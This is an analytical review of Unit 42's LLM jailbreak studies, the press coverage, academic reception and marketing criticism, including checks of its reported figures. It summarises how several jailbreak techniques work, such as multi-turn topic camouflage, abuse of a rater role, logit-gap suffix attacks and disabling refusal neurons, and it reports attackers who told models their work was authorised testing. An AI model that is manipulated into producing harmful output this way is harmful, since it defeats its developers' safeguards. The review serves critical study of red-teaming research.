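# Reception and criticism of Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's LLM jailbreak research

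## What Unit 42 published and how the press reported it

Unit 42 is the threat research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Most of its work concerns break-ins, and its latest yearly report, *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (Milburn, 2026), drew on more than 750 incidents across 50 countries. Since 2024 it has also published studies in which its researchers get AI chatbots to produce material that the chatbots' developers trained them to refuse. The security press quickly reported on these studies and repeated their numbers, sometimes in headlines. Because Palo Alto Networks sells products to guard against this problem, the studies are vendor research, and readers have reason to ask how reliable the numbers are and who outside the company has checked them.

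### Terms

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. Developers use alignment training to try to make the model far more likely to refuse an unsafe request than to comply, as Unit 42 explains in *Logit-Gap Steering*. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages.

Companies that run chatbots often add a content filter, a separate system that checks the user's message before the model receives it and the model's answer before the user does, and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. A filter has to be quick, so it is usually much less capable than the model it protects. "Guardrail" covers both the filter and the model's training, which makes the coverage of Unit 42 confusing. The filter may still block a jailbreak that gets past the training, and a reporter who writes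 only that the guardrails failed doesn't tell readers which ones.

Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. With thousands of answers to read, they usually have another model, an LLM judge, decide which attempts succeeded using a written scale. The rate therefore depends on the scale and the cut-off as well as on the model under attack. Unit 42 acknowledges this in an appendix to *Deceptive Delight*, its first widely reported jailbreak study, calling estimation of the rate "inherently subjective".

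### The studies in order

- October 2024: *Deceptive Delight*, a multi-turn attack on eight models.
- December 2024: Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge*, a multi-turn attack on six models.
- Early 2025: a post in which Unit 42 turned three jailbreak techniques on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a study in which Unit 42 tested 17 generative AI products on the web.
- 2025: logit-gap steering, a way of measuring how narrowly a model's training favours refusal, and of overcoming it.
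- March 2026: a study of LLM judges that companies use as guardrails, and Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, which measured how often automated rephrasing gets a forbidden request through.
- August 2026: Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, on how few of a model's neurons carry its refusals.

The two studies from 2024 made Unit 42's name in this field.

### Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge

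The Deceptive Delight technique hides a forbidden subject among harmless ones over two or three messages. The researchers tested it on 40 unsafe topics, which they wrote by hand in six categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. They made five versions of the attack for each topic and ran each version five times on each of eight unnamed models, which gives the 8,000 cases (40 × 5 × 5 × 8) in the post's summary. Repeating a test shows how steady a model's behaviour is but adds no new subject matter, so the results rest on 40 topics from one team. Unit 42 warned that its comparison between categories might reflect the topics it had chosen and the way its judge rated them.

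The judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 5, one for harmfulness and one for relevance and detail. An attempt counted as a success if both scores were at least 3. The average attack success rate was 5.8% when the researchers sent the unsafe topics to the models directly and 64.6% when they used the technique. With the technique, the rate ranged from 48% to 80.6% across models. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers* cited both ends of that range from the post. A third message usually helped the attacker, but a fourth brought no further gain.

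Unit 42 switched off all content filters to test the models' own training, so the 64.6% figure does not describe a product with its filters running. The figure also depends on the cut-off of 3, which was a judgement call. Unit 42 plotted the results at other cut-offs, and at 5 the success rates fell sharply on every model. It deserves credit for publishing that chart, which none of the news reports discussed below mentioned.

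Bad Likert Judge followed on 31 December 2024. In this technique, an attacker asks the model to rate harmful text, then uses its role as rater to get it to write such text. Unit 42 ran 1,440 cases on six models, which it again did not name. As before, it first tested how well the models' own training resisted the attack, then repeated the test with the strongest available filters on. Seven of the eight categories tested covered harmful content, from harassment to malware. The eighth was system prompt leakage, in which a model reveals the hidden instructions that guide its behaviour.

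The researchers checked their LLM judge by scoring a set of answers by hand, and its verdicts matched theirs in 85% of cases. The judge's errors went in both directions (a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.83), so they should partly cancel out in an average, though less reliably in a single category on a single model. For Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 had instead relied on other researchers' evidence that LLM judges work well.

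Both results come from 2024 models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four newer models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Because models vary this much, an average over unnamed 2024 models doesn't show how easy any particular current model is to jailbreak.

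### Recalculating the Bad Likert Judge figures

The Bad Likert Judge post gives two conflicting figures for its main result, the average increase in attack success rate. Unit 42 put the increase at "more than 60%" in the summary and "over 75 percentage points" in the results section. The chart captions contain enough information to work out which figure is closer.

Unit 42 did not publish the comparison below, which is reconstructed from rounded averages in captions. Each caption gives a model's average attack success rate with the technique across all eight categories. The comparison leaves out system prompt leakage, which distorts those averages because the technique scored 100% in that category on Model 1 and 0% on the other five models. Model 2, for example, averaged 72% over eight categories, for a total of 576, which gives 82.3% when divided by the remaining seven. The baseline scores,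 which come from sending the requests without any technique, are adjusted the same way.

| Model | Caption average, 8 categories (%) | Under attack, 7 categories (%) | Baseline, 7 categories (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| 2 | 72 | 82.3 | 0.9 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 73 | 83.4 | 3.7 | 79.7 |
| 4 | 74 | 84.6 | 2.9 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 36.6 | 5.7 | 30.9 |
| 6 | 77 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 28.6 |
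| Average | 68.2 | 75.5 | 12.1 | 63.4 |

The baseline for Model 6 comes directly from Unit 42's overall chart. That chart also shows Model 6 at 87.6% under attack, and a later one shows Model 1 at 77.7%. Both figures are within a percentage point of the rebuilt values, which suggests that Unit 42 left system prompt leakage out of its overall averages too.

The technique raised the average attack success rate from about 12% to about 75%, an increase of about 63 percentage points. The 75 appears to be the final rate, mistakenly reported as the increase. The "more than 60%" is the right number but should be in percentage points, since a 60% increase on a 12% baseline would give a rate of about 19%.

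The figures for three of the six models are also enough to rule out an average rise of 75 points, which would require a total rise of 450 points. Model 6 rose 28.2 points, from 59.4% to 87.6%. Model 5 ended at 36.9% and Model 1 at 77.7%, so they rose by at most 36.9 and 77.7 points. The other three models would have to account for at least 307 points, or more than 100 each, which is impossible for a percentage that can only range from 0 to 100.

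The post's figure for content filters has a similar fault. Unit 42 wrote that filters cut the ASR by an average of 89.2 percentage points, but no model started above 87.6%, so an average drop that large was impossible. The figure is most likely a proportional cut, which would mean that filters removed about nine tenths of the successful attacks and left an average ASR of around 8%, though the post does not confirm this.

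None of this overturns the finding, because a rise of 63 points is large and four of the six models went from nearly always refusing to usually complying. But the slip appeared in a public post from a large security company, and anyone could have caught it by redoing the arithmetic from the captions.

### What the trade press repeated

Deceptive Delight had only one headline number, and reporters repeated it accurately. SecurityWeek's *'Deceptive Delight' Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* gave the 65% average success rate and noted that the eight models were unnamed. ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models* compared the 65% with the 5.8% baseline. Neither article mentioned that Unit 42 had turned the filters off, so a reader could easily conclude that two thirds of such attempts would work on the chatbots the public uses.

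SC Media was more careful, reporting the missing filters and the judge's cut-off. It was also the only one of the three outlets to compare the result with someone else's data, citing the security company Pillar Security's finding that about 20% of real-world jailbreak attempts succeeded. The two rates measure different things, since Unit 42 tested a single technique on models without filters, while Pillar Security's figure covers real-world attempts of all kinds. Still, the comparison gives some sense of how far laboratory results can differ from ordinary use.

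The figures reported for Bad Likert Judge depended on which part of the post the writer had used. PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* quoted the "more than 60%" from the summary. The Hacker News did too, and also repeated the impossible 89.2 points. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models' evaluation skills against them* also used the 60% figure and added an average success rate under attack of 71.6%. That average falls between the plain mean of the figures in the captions and the reconstruction above. It is also enough to rule out a 75-point rise, since a rate cannot rise by more than the level it reaches.

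Techopedia's *'Bad Likert Judge' AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* used the 75% figure twice, once as the average increase and once, in its list of key points, as the average success rate. The second use matches the reconstruction, probably by luck. The law firm Hogan Lovells also reported an average increase of 75%, in *Cybersecurity researchers discover "Bad Likert Judge" a new AI jailbreaking technique*. Writers who took the increase from the summary at the top of Unit 42's post reported a sounder number than those who took it from the results.

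Journalists introduced some errors themselves. The Hacker News wrote that the six models came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, although Unit 42 had withheld the names to avoid creating false impressions about particular providers. The mistake may have come from a list of widely used content filters that the post refers readers to. Dark Reading also named OpenAI in its headline, *'Bad Likert Judge' Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs*. According to its teaser, the technique raises the likelihood of "a successful cyberattack by 60%", but Unit 42 had measured whether a chatbot would write harmful text and did not test attacks on computer systems.

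Techopedia was the only outlet to try the technique. Its reporter ran it on three free chatbots, Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT 4o-mini and DeepSeek, and called it 100% effective on all of them, but added that the answers were "not too alarming". Gemini gave general advice about malware and refused to write any code. On the three-point scale that Unit 42 gave its judge, an answer that is relevant but too thin to be harmful earns a 2, and much of what Techopedia describes sounds like a 2. The trial was small and informal, but it shows how the success rate for the same set of answers can depend on how harmful an answer must be to count.

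Unit 42 wrote in both posts that the technique "targets edge cases and does not necessarily reflect typical LLM use cases", and that it believed most AI models are safe when people operate them responsibly. PYMNTS and Techopedia quoted this caveat, and the others left it out.

| Report | Figure repeated | Outside comment on the study | Filters off in the main test | Edge-case caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
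| *Deceptive Delight* | | | | |
| SC Media | 65%, from a 5.8% baseline | None | Stated | Absent |
| SecurityWeek | 65% | None | Absent | Absent |
| ITPro | 65%, from a 5.8% baseline | None | Absent | Absent |
| *Bad Likert Judge* | | | | |
| SC Media | Rise of "more than 60%"; level of 71.6% | None | Implied by a separate result with filters on | Absent |
| Techopedia | 75%, as both rise and level | None, but ran its own trial | Implied by a separate result with filters on | Quoted |
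| PYMNTS | Rise of "more than 60%" | None | Absent | Quoted |
| The Hacker News | Rise of "more than 60%" | None | Implied by a separate result with filters on | Absent |

The column for outside comment shows that none of the seven reports carried a new remark on the study from an academic, a model developer or a rival company. PYMNTS came closest, but it used an older warning from the security firm Trend Micro and a Unit 42 director's testimony to lawmakers from eight months earlier. Such wide coverage is evidence that the work attracted attention, but not that anybody had checked it. None of the Bad Likert Judge reports commented on the discrepancy between 60 and 75.

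### Coverage in 2026

Infosecurity Magazine and Techzine both covered Unit 42's March 2026 jailbreak studies without outside comment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Major Security Gaps in LLM Guardrails* quoted Unit 42 and repeated a 99% success rate against LLM judges. Techzine's *AI chatbots can still tell you how to make a bomb* noted that Unit 42 had not named the models in its rephrasing study.

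By late summer the press was using Unit 42 mainly as a source on intrusions that attackers carry out with AI, rather than on jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, published on 27 August 2026, came out of a media briefing. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, called the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity". He described an attack on a customer in which the intruder used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under 10 hours, and estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 10 days. Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's head of threat intelligence, was a little more reserved, and said attackers were using AI "piece by piece" and not yet for whole operations at once. The article quotes only these two Unit 42 employees.

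Unit 42's own malware research from about the same time was less alarming than that briefing. Of 405 malware samples with some AI component, Unit 42 found only 12 on computers running Palo Alto Networks' protection software. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions. The count covers only malware, and only on machines the company could see, so it does not contradict Rubin's case, but it suggests that such cases were still the exception in August.

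In September, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach an enterprise network within hours. In November, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reported Unit 42's finding that Chinese-speaking attackers had run 25 AI-driven operations against at least 19 organisations, and had gained access or taken data at 10 of them. Unit 42 judged that AI had increased the volume of the attacks but not their complexity.

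According to that report, the attackers told the models they used, from the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek, that the work was authorised security testing. None of the models refused, so the attackers did not need jailbreak techniques as elaborate as those of 2024.

Later that month, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked more campaigns of this kind in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. Unit 42 listed 13 articles between 15 October and 12 November 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, four were about attackers using AI and none was a jailbreak study.

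## How academic researchers have received the work

Most of the case that Unit 42 has added to knowledge rests on one paper, *Logit-Gap Steering*, which Tung-Ling Li and Hongliang Liu of Palo Alto Networks first posted in June 2025. In the October 2026 version, they state that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it for its 2026 main track. Outside reviewers therefore judged the paper worth publishing, whereas the two studies from 2024 came out as blog posts. Li and Liu also named the models they tested, used public sets of harmful requests and supplied their code, so other researchers can rerun the work.

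### What the logit gap measures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each one, it gives every token it knows a raw score, or logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Refusals tend to open with words like "Sorry" and compliant answers with words like "Certainly". Li and Liu calculate the logit gap for the first token of an answer by taking the highest score on a list of refusing tokens and subtracting the highest score on a list of agreeing ones. A large positive gap means the model is much more likely to refuse, and a gap near zero means it is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

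Small differences in the gap matter a great deal, because a gap of *g* makes the leading refusing token e^*g* times as likely as the leading agreeing one. Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful requests in three small models, before and after alignment training. The median rose from −3.8 to 1.5 in an Alibaba Qwen model, from 0.8 to 12.7 in a Meta Llama model and from 2.4 to 14.8 in a Google Gemma model. A gap of 1.5 makes the refusing token about 4.5 times as likely as the agreeing one, while a gap of 12.7 makes it more than 300,000 times as likely.

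The measure only makes sense if a model's first token determines whether it refuses. With no attack, the first token on the same requests came from the list of refusal tokens 98.8% of the time for Llama, 96% for Gemma and 92.1% for Qwen, so the assumption mostly holds.

Researchers already knew that alignment training makes harmful answers less likely without removing them, and Li and Liu credit that finding to work from 2023. They add a number that anyone with access to a model's scores can calculate with little computing power. A developer could use it to see whether a new round of training made refusals more or less secure.

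The gap is harder to compare between model families because it depends on which tokens are on the lists. In the 2025 version, Li and Liu described Qwen's gap as markedly higher than Llama's, which they put at 2 to 4, but the 2026 medians are 1.5 for Qwen and 12.7 for Llama. The two versions used different token lists and model sizes, which may explain the reversal. Even so, the gap alone is a weak basis for a company choosing between two suppliers' models.

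### What changed between the versions

The 2025 version was an attack paper subtitled "Efficient Short-Path Suffix Jailbreaks for Aligned Large Language Models". By October 2026 the subtitle was "A Forward-Pass Diagnostic for Alignment Robustness". Li and Liu wrote that they did not claim such attacks were new, and they presented the attack as a way to test the diagnostic.

They also relabelled the main result. Press reports in 2025 repeated a success rate of 80–100% on a single attempt. That range fits 11 of the 13 models in the 2025 version if any answer other than a refusal counts as a success. The other two models scored 46% and 61%. A stricter table in the same version, which also required the answer to stay on the subject, gave 38–95%. The 2026 version uses a similarly strict measure and reports 38–96%, but it counts a request as a success if any of eight attempts works.

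| | 2025 version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, as labelled | One | Eight combined |
| Range across 13 models (strict measure) | 37.9–95.2% | 38–96% |
| Average (strict measure) | 77.0%, calculated from the table | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.9% | 38–40% for eight attempts; 4–15% for one |

The single-attempt results reported in 2025 almost exactly match the eight-attempt results in the 2026 version, both on average and on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models tested. Eight attempts should succeed far more often than one, and in the 2026 version they do on Qwen2.5-72B. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 figures already combined several attempts and were mislabeled. If this inference is right, the reporters who wrote about single attempts were repeating the paper's mistake.

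It would also mean that the comparison in the 2025 version was unfair. The baseline was GCG, an automated attack from 2023 that researchers often use for comparison. Li and Liu's method averaged 77% over the strict table and GCG averaged 35%, a lead of 42 points. In the 2026 version, both methods get eight attempts, GCG has some extra help, and the lead is 12 points (76.9% against 64.7%). On single attempts, the better of two variants of the new method scored higher on 9 of 13 models with one set of requests and on 6 of 13 with the other. Li and Liu treat those wins as descriptive only, because the margins of error overlap on the remaining models.

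The later paper makes more modest claims and is much easier to believe. Li and Liu had developed the attack on 50 of the 520 requests, so they checked whether it did better on those than on the other 470. It did slightly worse (75.8% against 77%). They also now call the link between the gap and the success rate an internal consistency check rather than a prediction, because their attack works by shrinking the gap.

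Li and Liu tested their LLM judge against human labels for 300 answers, 100 from each model family. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.86), which is good agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Because Li and Liu wrote the human labels themselves, the test shows that the judge applies their idea of a jailbreak fairly consistently, but not that an outsider would label the answers the same way.

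### The coverage in August 2025

Most readers learned of the paper from an article in The Register, which Slashdot's *One Long Sentence is All It Takes To Make LLMs Misbehave* shared with a wider audience. According to the article, the jailbreak was a long run-on sentence with terrible grammar. *One long sentence is all it takes to make LLMs misbehave* (2025), a post on the personal link blog jmason.ie, called it "another bizarre behaviour of LLM safety features".

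Li and Liu did suggest the run-on sentence in the 2025 version, as a rule of thumb. They inferred it from an open-source stand-in for the reward model used in training and warned that the stand-in's readings were noisy. Journalists added the claim about bad grammar. The method favoured text that the model itself scored as natural, and several of the attack texts in the paper's appendix contain complete sentences, so one long sentence is evidently not enough.

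heise online's *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely* moved further from the source. The German news site described logit-gap steering as a solution that Unit 42 had developed, although it is the name of the attack. It also treated the jailbreak as a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. That is a different problem, because in a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker.

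Slashdot's readers spent most of the thread arguing about whether a computer's words can cause harm. One did address the research, answering the claim that it "introduces a critical concept" with "No it doesn't. It is already completely obvious to everyone." This is a fair reply to Slashdot's summary, because the passage quoted there covers only the limits of alignment training, which were already well known. The objection doesn't apply to the measurements, which the summary left out.

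In its own post about the paper, Unit 42 reported a success rate above 75% on gpt-oss-20b. Readers could not check that figure in the paper, which first appeared before OpenAI released the model. Unit 42 also urged researchers to read the full paper but gave the reference number of a different one, a 2024 study of refusal by another team.

### Perturbation probing

In *Perturbation Probing*, a follow-up to Li and Liu's earlier work, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) searched for the individual neurons that push a model towards refusing. In the main experiment, they switched off 50 neurons, about 0.014% of those examined, and gave the model 520 harmful requests. The form of the answer changed in 80% of cases, but the model produced harmful material in only 3 of the 520, each time with a disclaimer. They concluded that these neurons control how the model words a refusal, not whether it refuses.

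In its August 2026 post about the paper, Unit 42 reports the 80% figure but leaves out the 3 in 520. It concludes that refusal "lives in a thin template layer" that an attacker with access to a model's internals could disable, and it recommends Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks product, for the protection that this layer cannot provide. The experiment doesn't support that argument, because the model still withheld harmful material more than 99% of the time with the 50 neurons off.

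The 50-neuron figure comes from Qwen3-4B, and the same kind of intervention had no effect on Gemma. Unit 42 proposes a "safety fragility score" based on a ratio. Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in how far safety behaviour shifted when 50 neurons were switched off. The name is too strong until someone shows that a larger shift leads to more harmful answers.

Refusals may still be fragile in other ways. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that disabling a single component of Llama 2 raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%. That is much better evidence for the warning than Unit 42's own experiment, though it concerns an older model.

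### Citations and use by other researchers

*Perturbation Probing* reuses the logit gap, but two of its three authors invented the measure, so the paper is weak evidence that other researchers have adopted it. The known citations of the two 2024 techniques are too few to show how often the field cites them. *Behind the Mask* (2025), a study of jailbreaks that hide harmful intent in innocent language, cites Jay Chen and Royce Lu's Deceptive Delight post to support the general point that models struggle to tell harmless instructions from disguised harmful ones when they rely on surface cues. The citation doesn't depend on the post's 65% success rate.

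An attack becomes better established in the literature when other teams use it as a baseline for new attacks. An October 2026 paper on multi-turn attacks used GOAT, ActorAttack and Microsoft's Crescendo as baselines. Unit 42's 2024 posts make poor baselines because Unit 42 withheld the model names and scored the answers on its own scales. Academic teams tend to share their model names and scoring scales. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks, judged every attack with the same public instructions and counted only scores of 4 or more on a scale of 1 to 5 as successes.

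Some recent evidence also complicates the idea that such attacks work because they use several messages. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker had up to ten rounds in each of 15 conversations with Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2. It succeeded in four, and in three of those the model complied in the first round. Fifteen conversations are too few for a firm conclusion, and Unit 42 found that a third message usually helped with the 2024 models it tested.

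The test equipment maker Keysight also explains Deceptive Delight to its customers in a 2025 blog post, *Camouflage & Distraction*, and credits Unit 42. Like heise, Keysight classifies the technique as prompt injection.

### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

Some researchers doubt that another jailbreak is worth publishing. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference, Javier Rando compared the field to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for years over small gains. Rando argued that the first jailbreaks were valuable because they showed that rewording a request could defeat a model's refusals, but that most later papers only raise the success rate of an attack that exploits the same weakness. As evidence, he noted that researchers still test defences with the original GCG attack and ignore its slightly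 improved successors.

He draws a comparison with the buffer overflow, a classic software flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a program's memory. After the first famous paper on it, the work that mattered found fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw or defended against it, and security researchers did not publish hundreds of variations.

Rando would still welcome a jailbreak that breaks a defence whose makers claim it is robust, one that reveals a new kind of vulnerability, and work on new kinds of system, such as agents and models that take images. He ruled out new fictional scenarios, new encodings and small changes that get around the latest patch.

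Rando also recorded three replies from colleagues. One was that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should share the task. He agreed, but thought posts like his could still encourage reflection. The other two were that incremental papers draw people into the field and that they build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepted these too, though he would rather newcomers started on more promising problems.

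The colleagues' third reply was that systems are getting safer. Rando conceded that they are harder to break in practice, but attributed most of the improvement to closed commercial systems with many components. He maintained that nobody had solved the worst case and that closed systems make progress harder to measure. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that research on attacks and defences is in a worse state for language models than for the simpler systems before them. The third reply has since gained support, as two of the four models in FAR.AI's July 2026 test withstood its jailbreak attempts, though both are closed commercial models of the kind Rando described.

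Rando was writing about conference papers and did not mention Unit 42, but the 2024 posts do badly by his criteria. Unit 42 called Deceptive Delight "simple and straightforward", and hiding a bad request among innocent ones is close to the fictional scenarios he wanted people to stop inventing. Bad Likert Judge has a somewhat better claim to novelty because it exploits the model's role as a rater, but it still relies on giving the model a part to play. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* calls both techniques "novel", then applies them, along with Crescendo, to DeepSeek's chatbots. Trying known attacks on a newly released model can be useful to companies considering it, but Rando's exception was for new kinds of system. By his criteria, the most valuable part of the 2024 work may be the second round of Bad Likert Judge tests, which showed how much content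 filters help but attracted the least attention.

The logit-gap paper comes closer to what Rando wanted, especially in its second version, where Li and Liu use their jailbreak as a tool for evaluating safeguards. The 2025 version, with its table of wins over GCG, was closer to the work he criticized. All 13 models were also easy targets, and Li and Liu acknowledge that earlier methods could jailbreak them.

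They did test one published defence, a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1%, but cut their own attack's rate only from 76.9% to 76%. A developer who tested the filter only against GCG would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

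## The charge that the research is marketing, and the replies

In most of its jailbreak studies, Unit 42 recommends something that Palo Alto Networks sells. Critics of the AI security business say this kind of research is advertising, meant to frighten companies into buying content filters that don't work. Outsiders can't determine Unit 42's motives, but several teams, including Unit 42 itself, have tested whether filters work.

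### Schulhoff's account of the business

Sander Schulhoff makes the charge most fully in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, an essay from around the end of 2025. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking AI models. He writes that AI security companies mostly sell two products: software that automatically attacks a customer's model to find its weaknesses, and a filter to block such attacks.

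Schulhoff imagines a sale in which a company's head of security, worried about jailbreaks, asks a vendor for help. The vendor uses its attack software to get the company's model to write hate speech or give customers bad advice. It then offers a filter that it says will catch almost every attack, and the alarmed customer signs a large contract. Schulhoff admits that the example is "somewhat speculative".

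Schulhoff argues that the customer learns nothing from the demonstration, because the attack software always finds something. By his count there are more than 2,000 such systems, and nearly all of them succeed against any model. He also says that filters don't work. Vendors usually test them on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other models, so a filter can score very well without being tested against an attack designed to beat it. A proper test would use an adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. Schulhoff reports that people inside the industry share his doubts, for instance about filters that vendors test only in English. He also agrees with Rando that most new attack research is useless.

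Schulhoff adds that most customers don't have the problem. If a chatbot has no access to private data and can't take actions, a user who tricks it into writing something vile gets nothing they couldn't get from a public chatbot or a downloaded model. He is much more worried about agents that can read and send email. This is a serious objection to Unit 42's 2024 studies, which mostly measured whether a model would write harmful text. It applies less to companies whose chatbots talk to children or patients, because they have their own reasons to keep the chatbots off subjects like self-harm.

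One of his arguments is weak. He points out that the number of possible prompts has about a million zeroes, so a filter that catches 99% of attacks would still miss an astronomical number. But an attacker needs only one that works, and the total number of prompts is a poor guide to how long it takes to find one.

Schulhoff also has a commercial interest. His essay ends by advertising courses on attacking AI systems, a certification exam and private red-team engagements, in which his team attacks a client's system with permission. He stands to gain if companies lose faith in filters and pay for expertise instead.

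### How well the charge fits Unit 42

Palo Alto Networks was in this market by April 2025 at the latest, when it introduced Prisma AIRS, its platform for protecting AI systems (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). In July, it completed its purchase of Protect AI, which secures AI models and applications, and said that Protect AI's technology and staff would be "a cornerstone" of the platform (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Prisma AIRS inspects prompts and answers and blocks unsafe ones. According to GovConWire, the version launched in March 2026 also offers red teaming for AI agents. The platform therefore includes both products in Schulhoff's example.

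In May 2026, the company also announced Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense, a service to counter attackers who use AI (Rubin, 2026), and bought Portkey, whose software monitors and controls AI agents (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). Unit 42 published its two 2024 jailbreak studies before Prisma AIRS went on sale, but products take time to develop, so the dates don't show that the research came before the commercial interest.

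The blog post about logit-gap steering most closely matches Schulhoff's story. In it, Unit 42 reports that its researchers could jailbreak several models, concludes that relying only on a model's training is "an insufficient strategy", and says that companies also need content filters. The post ends by offering a paid Unit 42 AI Security Assessment and claiming that Prisma AIRS gives "the most comprehensive protection". Unit 42 gave no test results for that claim. In the later version of their paper, Li and Liu tested one filter, which was not a Palo Alto Networks product, and it barely affected their attack.

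Other Unit 42 posts also point readers to the company's products and services, some more relevant to the research than others. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, the March 2026 study of LLM judges, recommends Cortex AI-SPM, which looks for misconfigured AI agents and agents with too much access. The study was about a different problem, judges that are easy to fool. The September 2026 incident report by Cruz and colleagues has links to two Unit 42 services above the authors' names.

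Commercial influence on the conclusions would matter more than an advert at the edge of a page, which readers can easily ignore. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, complains of such influence across the whole industry in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He writes that security vendors publish little without an addition from the marketing department. When he asks researchers about a startling claim in one of their articles, he says, they often tell him that marketing changed the text and that they disagree with its conclusion.

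Hutchins doesn't mention Unit 42, and there is no evidence that marketing staff rewrote its posts. But some of the posts go further than the papers behind them. The August 2026 post, for instance, left out how rarely the experiment produced harmful material.

Unit 42's post about LLM judges is another example. It describes the judges as security gatekeepers and reports a 99% success rate in bypassing them. The underlying paper, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), treats them as graders that supply the reward when developers train a model. Its main result is a false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. At least some of the testing used AIME, a mathematics exam, which appears in the post's only chart. A grader accepting wrong answers to maths problems is good evidence that LLM judges are easy to sway, but weaker evidence that a judge screening for harmful content would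 fail 99% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine and other readers of the post would naturally take the figure to mean the latter.

### Which critics name Unit 42

No named expert seems to have described Unit 42's jailbreak research in particular as marketing. The best-known remarks of this kind had other targets.

David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI, called one jailbreak paper "an advert … shaped a bit like a paper". Its researchers had found that rewriting harmful requests as poems got them past many models' training, and most of them had ties to DexAI, which sells AI ethics services. A reader quoted Gerard's remark in a comment on Bruce Schneier's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, but hesitated to go as far. Schneier himself complained that the researchers had kept most of their poems secret. A similar complaint applies to Unit 42, which usually withholds the names of the models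 and filters it tests.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont coined the word "cyberslop" in response to a working paper from MIT Sloan and the vendor Safe Security. According to Magonia's *A.I. Cybersecurity Tool Marketing*, he uses it for trusted institutions that make baseless claims about AI threats to profit from their perceived expertise. The working paper attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT withdrew the paper after experts objected that it offered no evidence. By contrast, Unit 42's jailbreak studies, despite their faults, report what the researchers tested and how often it worked, and Unit 42's account of AI malware is restrained.

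Davi Ottenheimer came closest to criticising Unit 42 directly, in flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim* (2026). Palo Alto Networks had said in May 2026 that scanning its own code with Anthropic's Mythos model had led to 26 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, but Ottenheimer found only 23 for that day in the company's advisory feed. He also complained that the company's guide matched each of its recommendations to a Palo Alto Networks product, including Unit 42's Frontier AI Defense. He wasn't writing about jailbreaks, though, and he used a Unit 42 threat report as evidence against the guide, which suggests he trusts Unit 42's research more than its parent company's marketing.

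### What Unit 42's defenders can say

The caveats in the 2024 posts partly answer the charge. Unit 42 reassured customers that most AI models are safe when used responsibly, which would have been odd if it had only wanted to frighten them.

Unit 42 also points readers to other companies' filters. The Bad Likert Judge post refers to a list of widely used filters, apparently from the six companies that The Hacker News mistook for the makers of the tested models. In the prompt-fuzzing study, Unit 42 gives Microsoft's Azure content filtering and Prompt Shields as examples of existing safeguards. Although these mentions aren't recommendations, companies don't usually tell customers about rivals' products.

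Much of Unit 42's advice doesn't require a purchase. In its prompt-fuzzing study, Unit 42 tells companies to define their chatbot's purpose narrowly, give it as few permissions as possible, check its answers and limit how many requests a user can send. Schulhoff similarly tells companies to restrict what data a model can reach and to run any code it writes in isolation.

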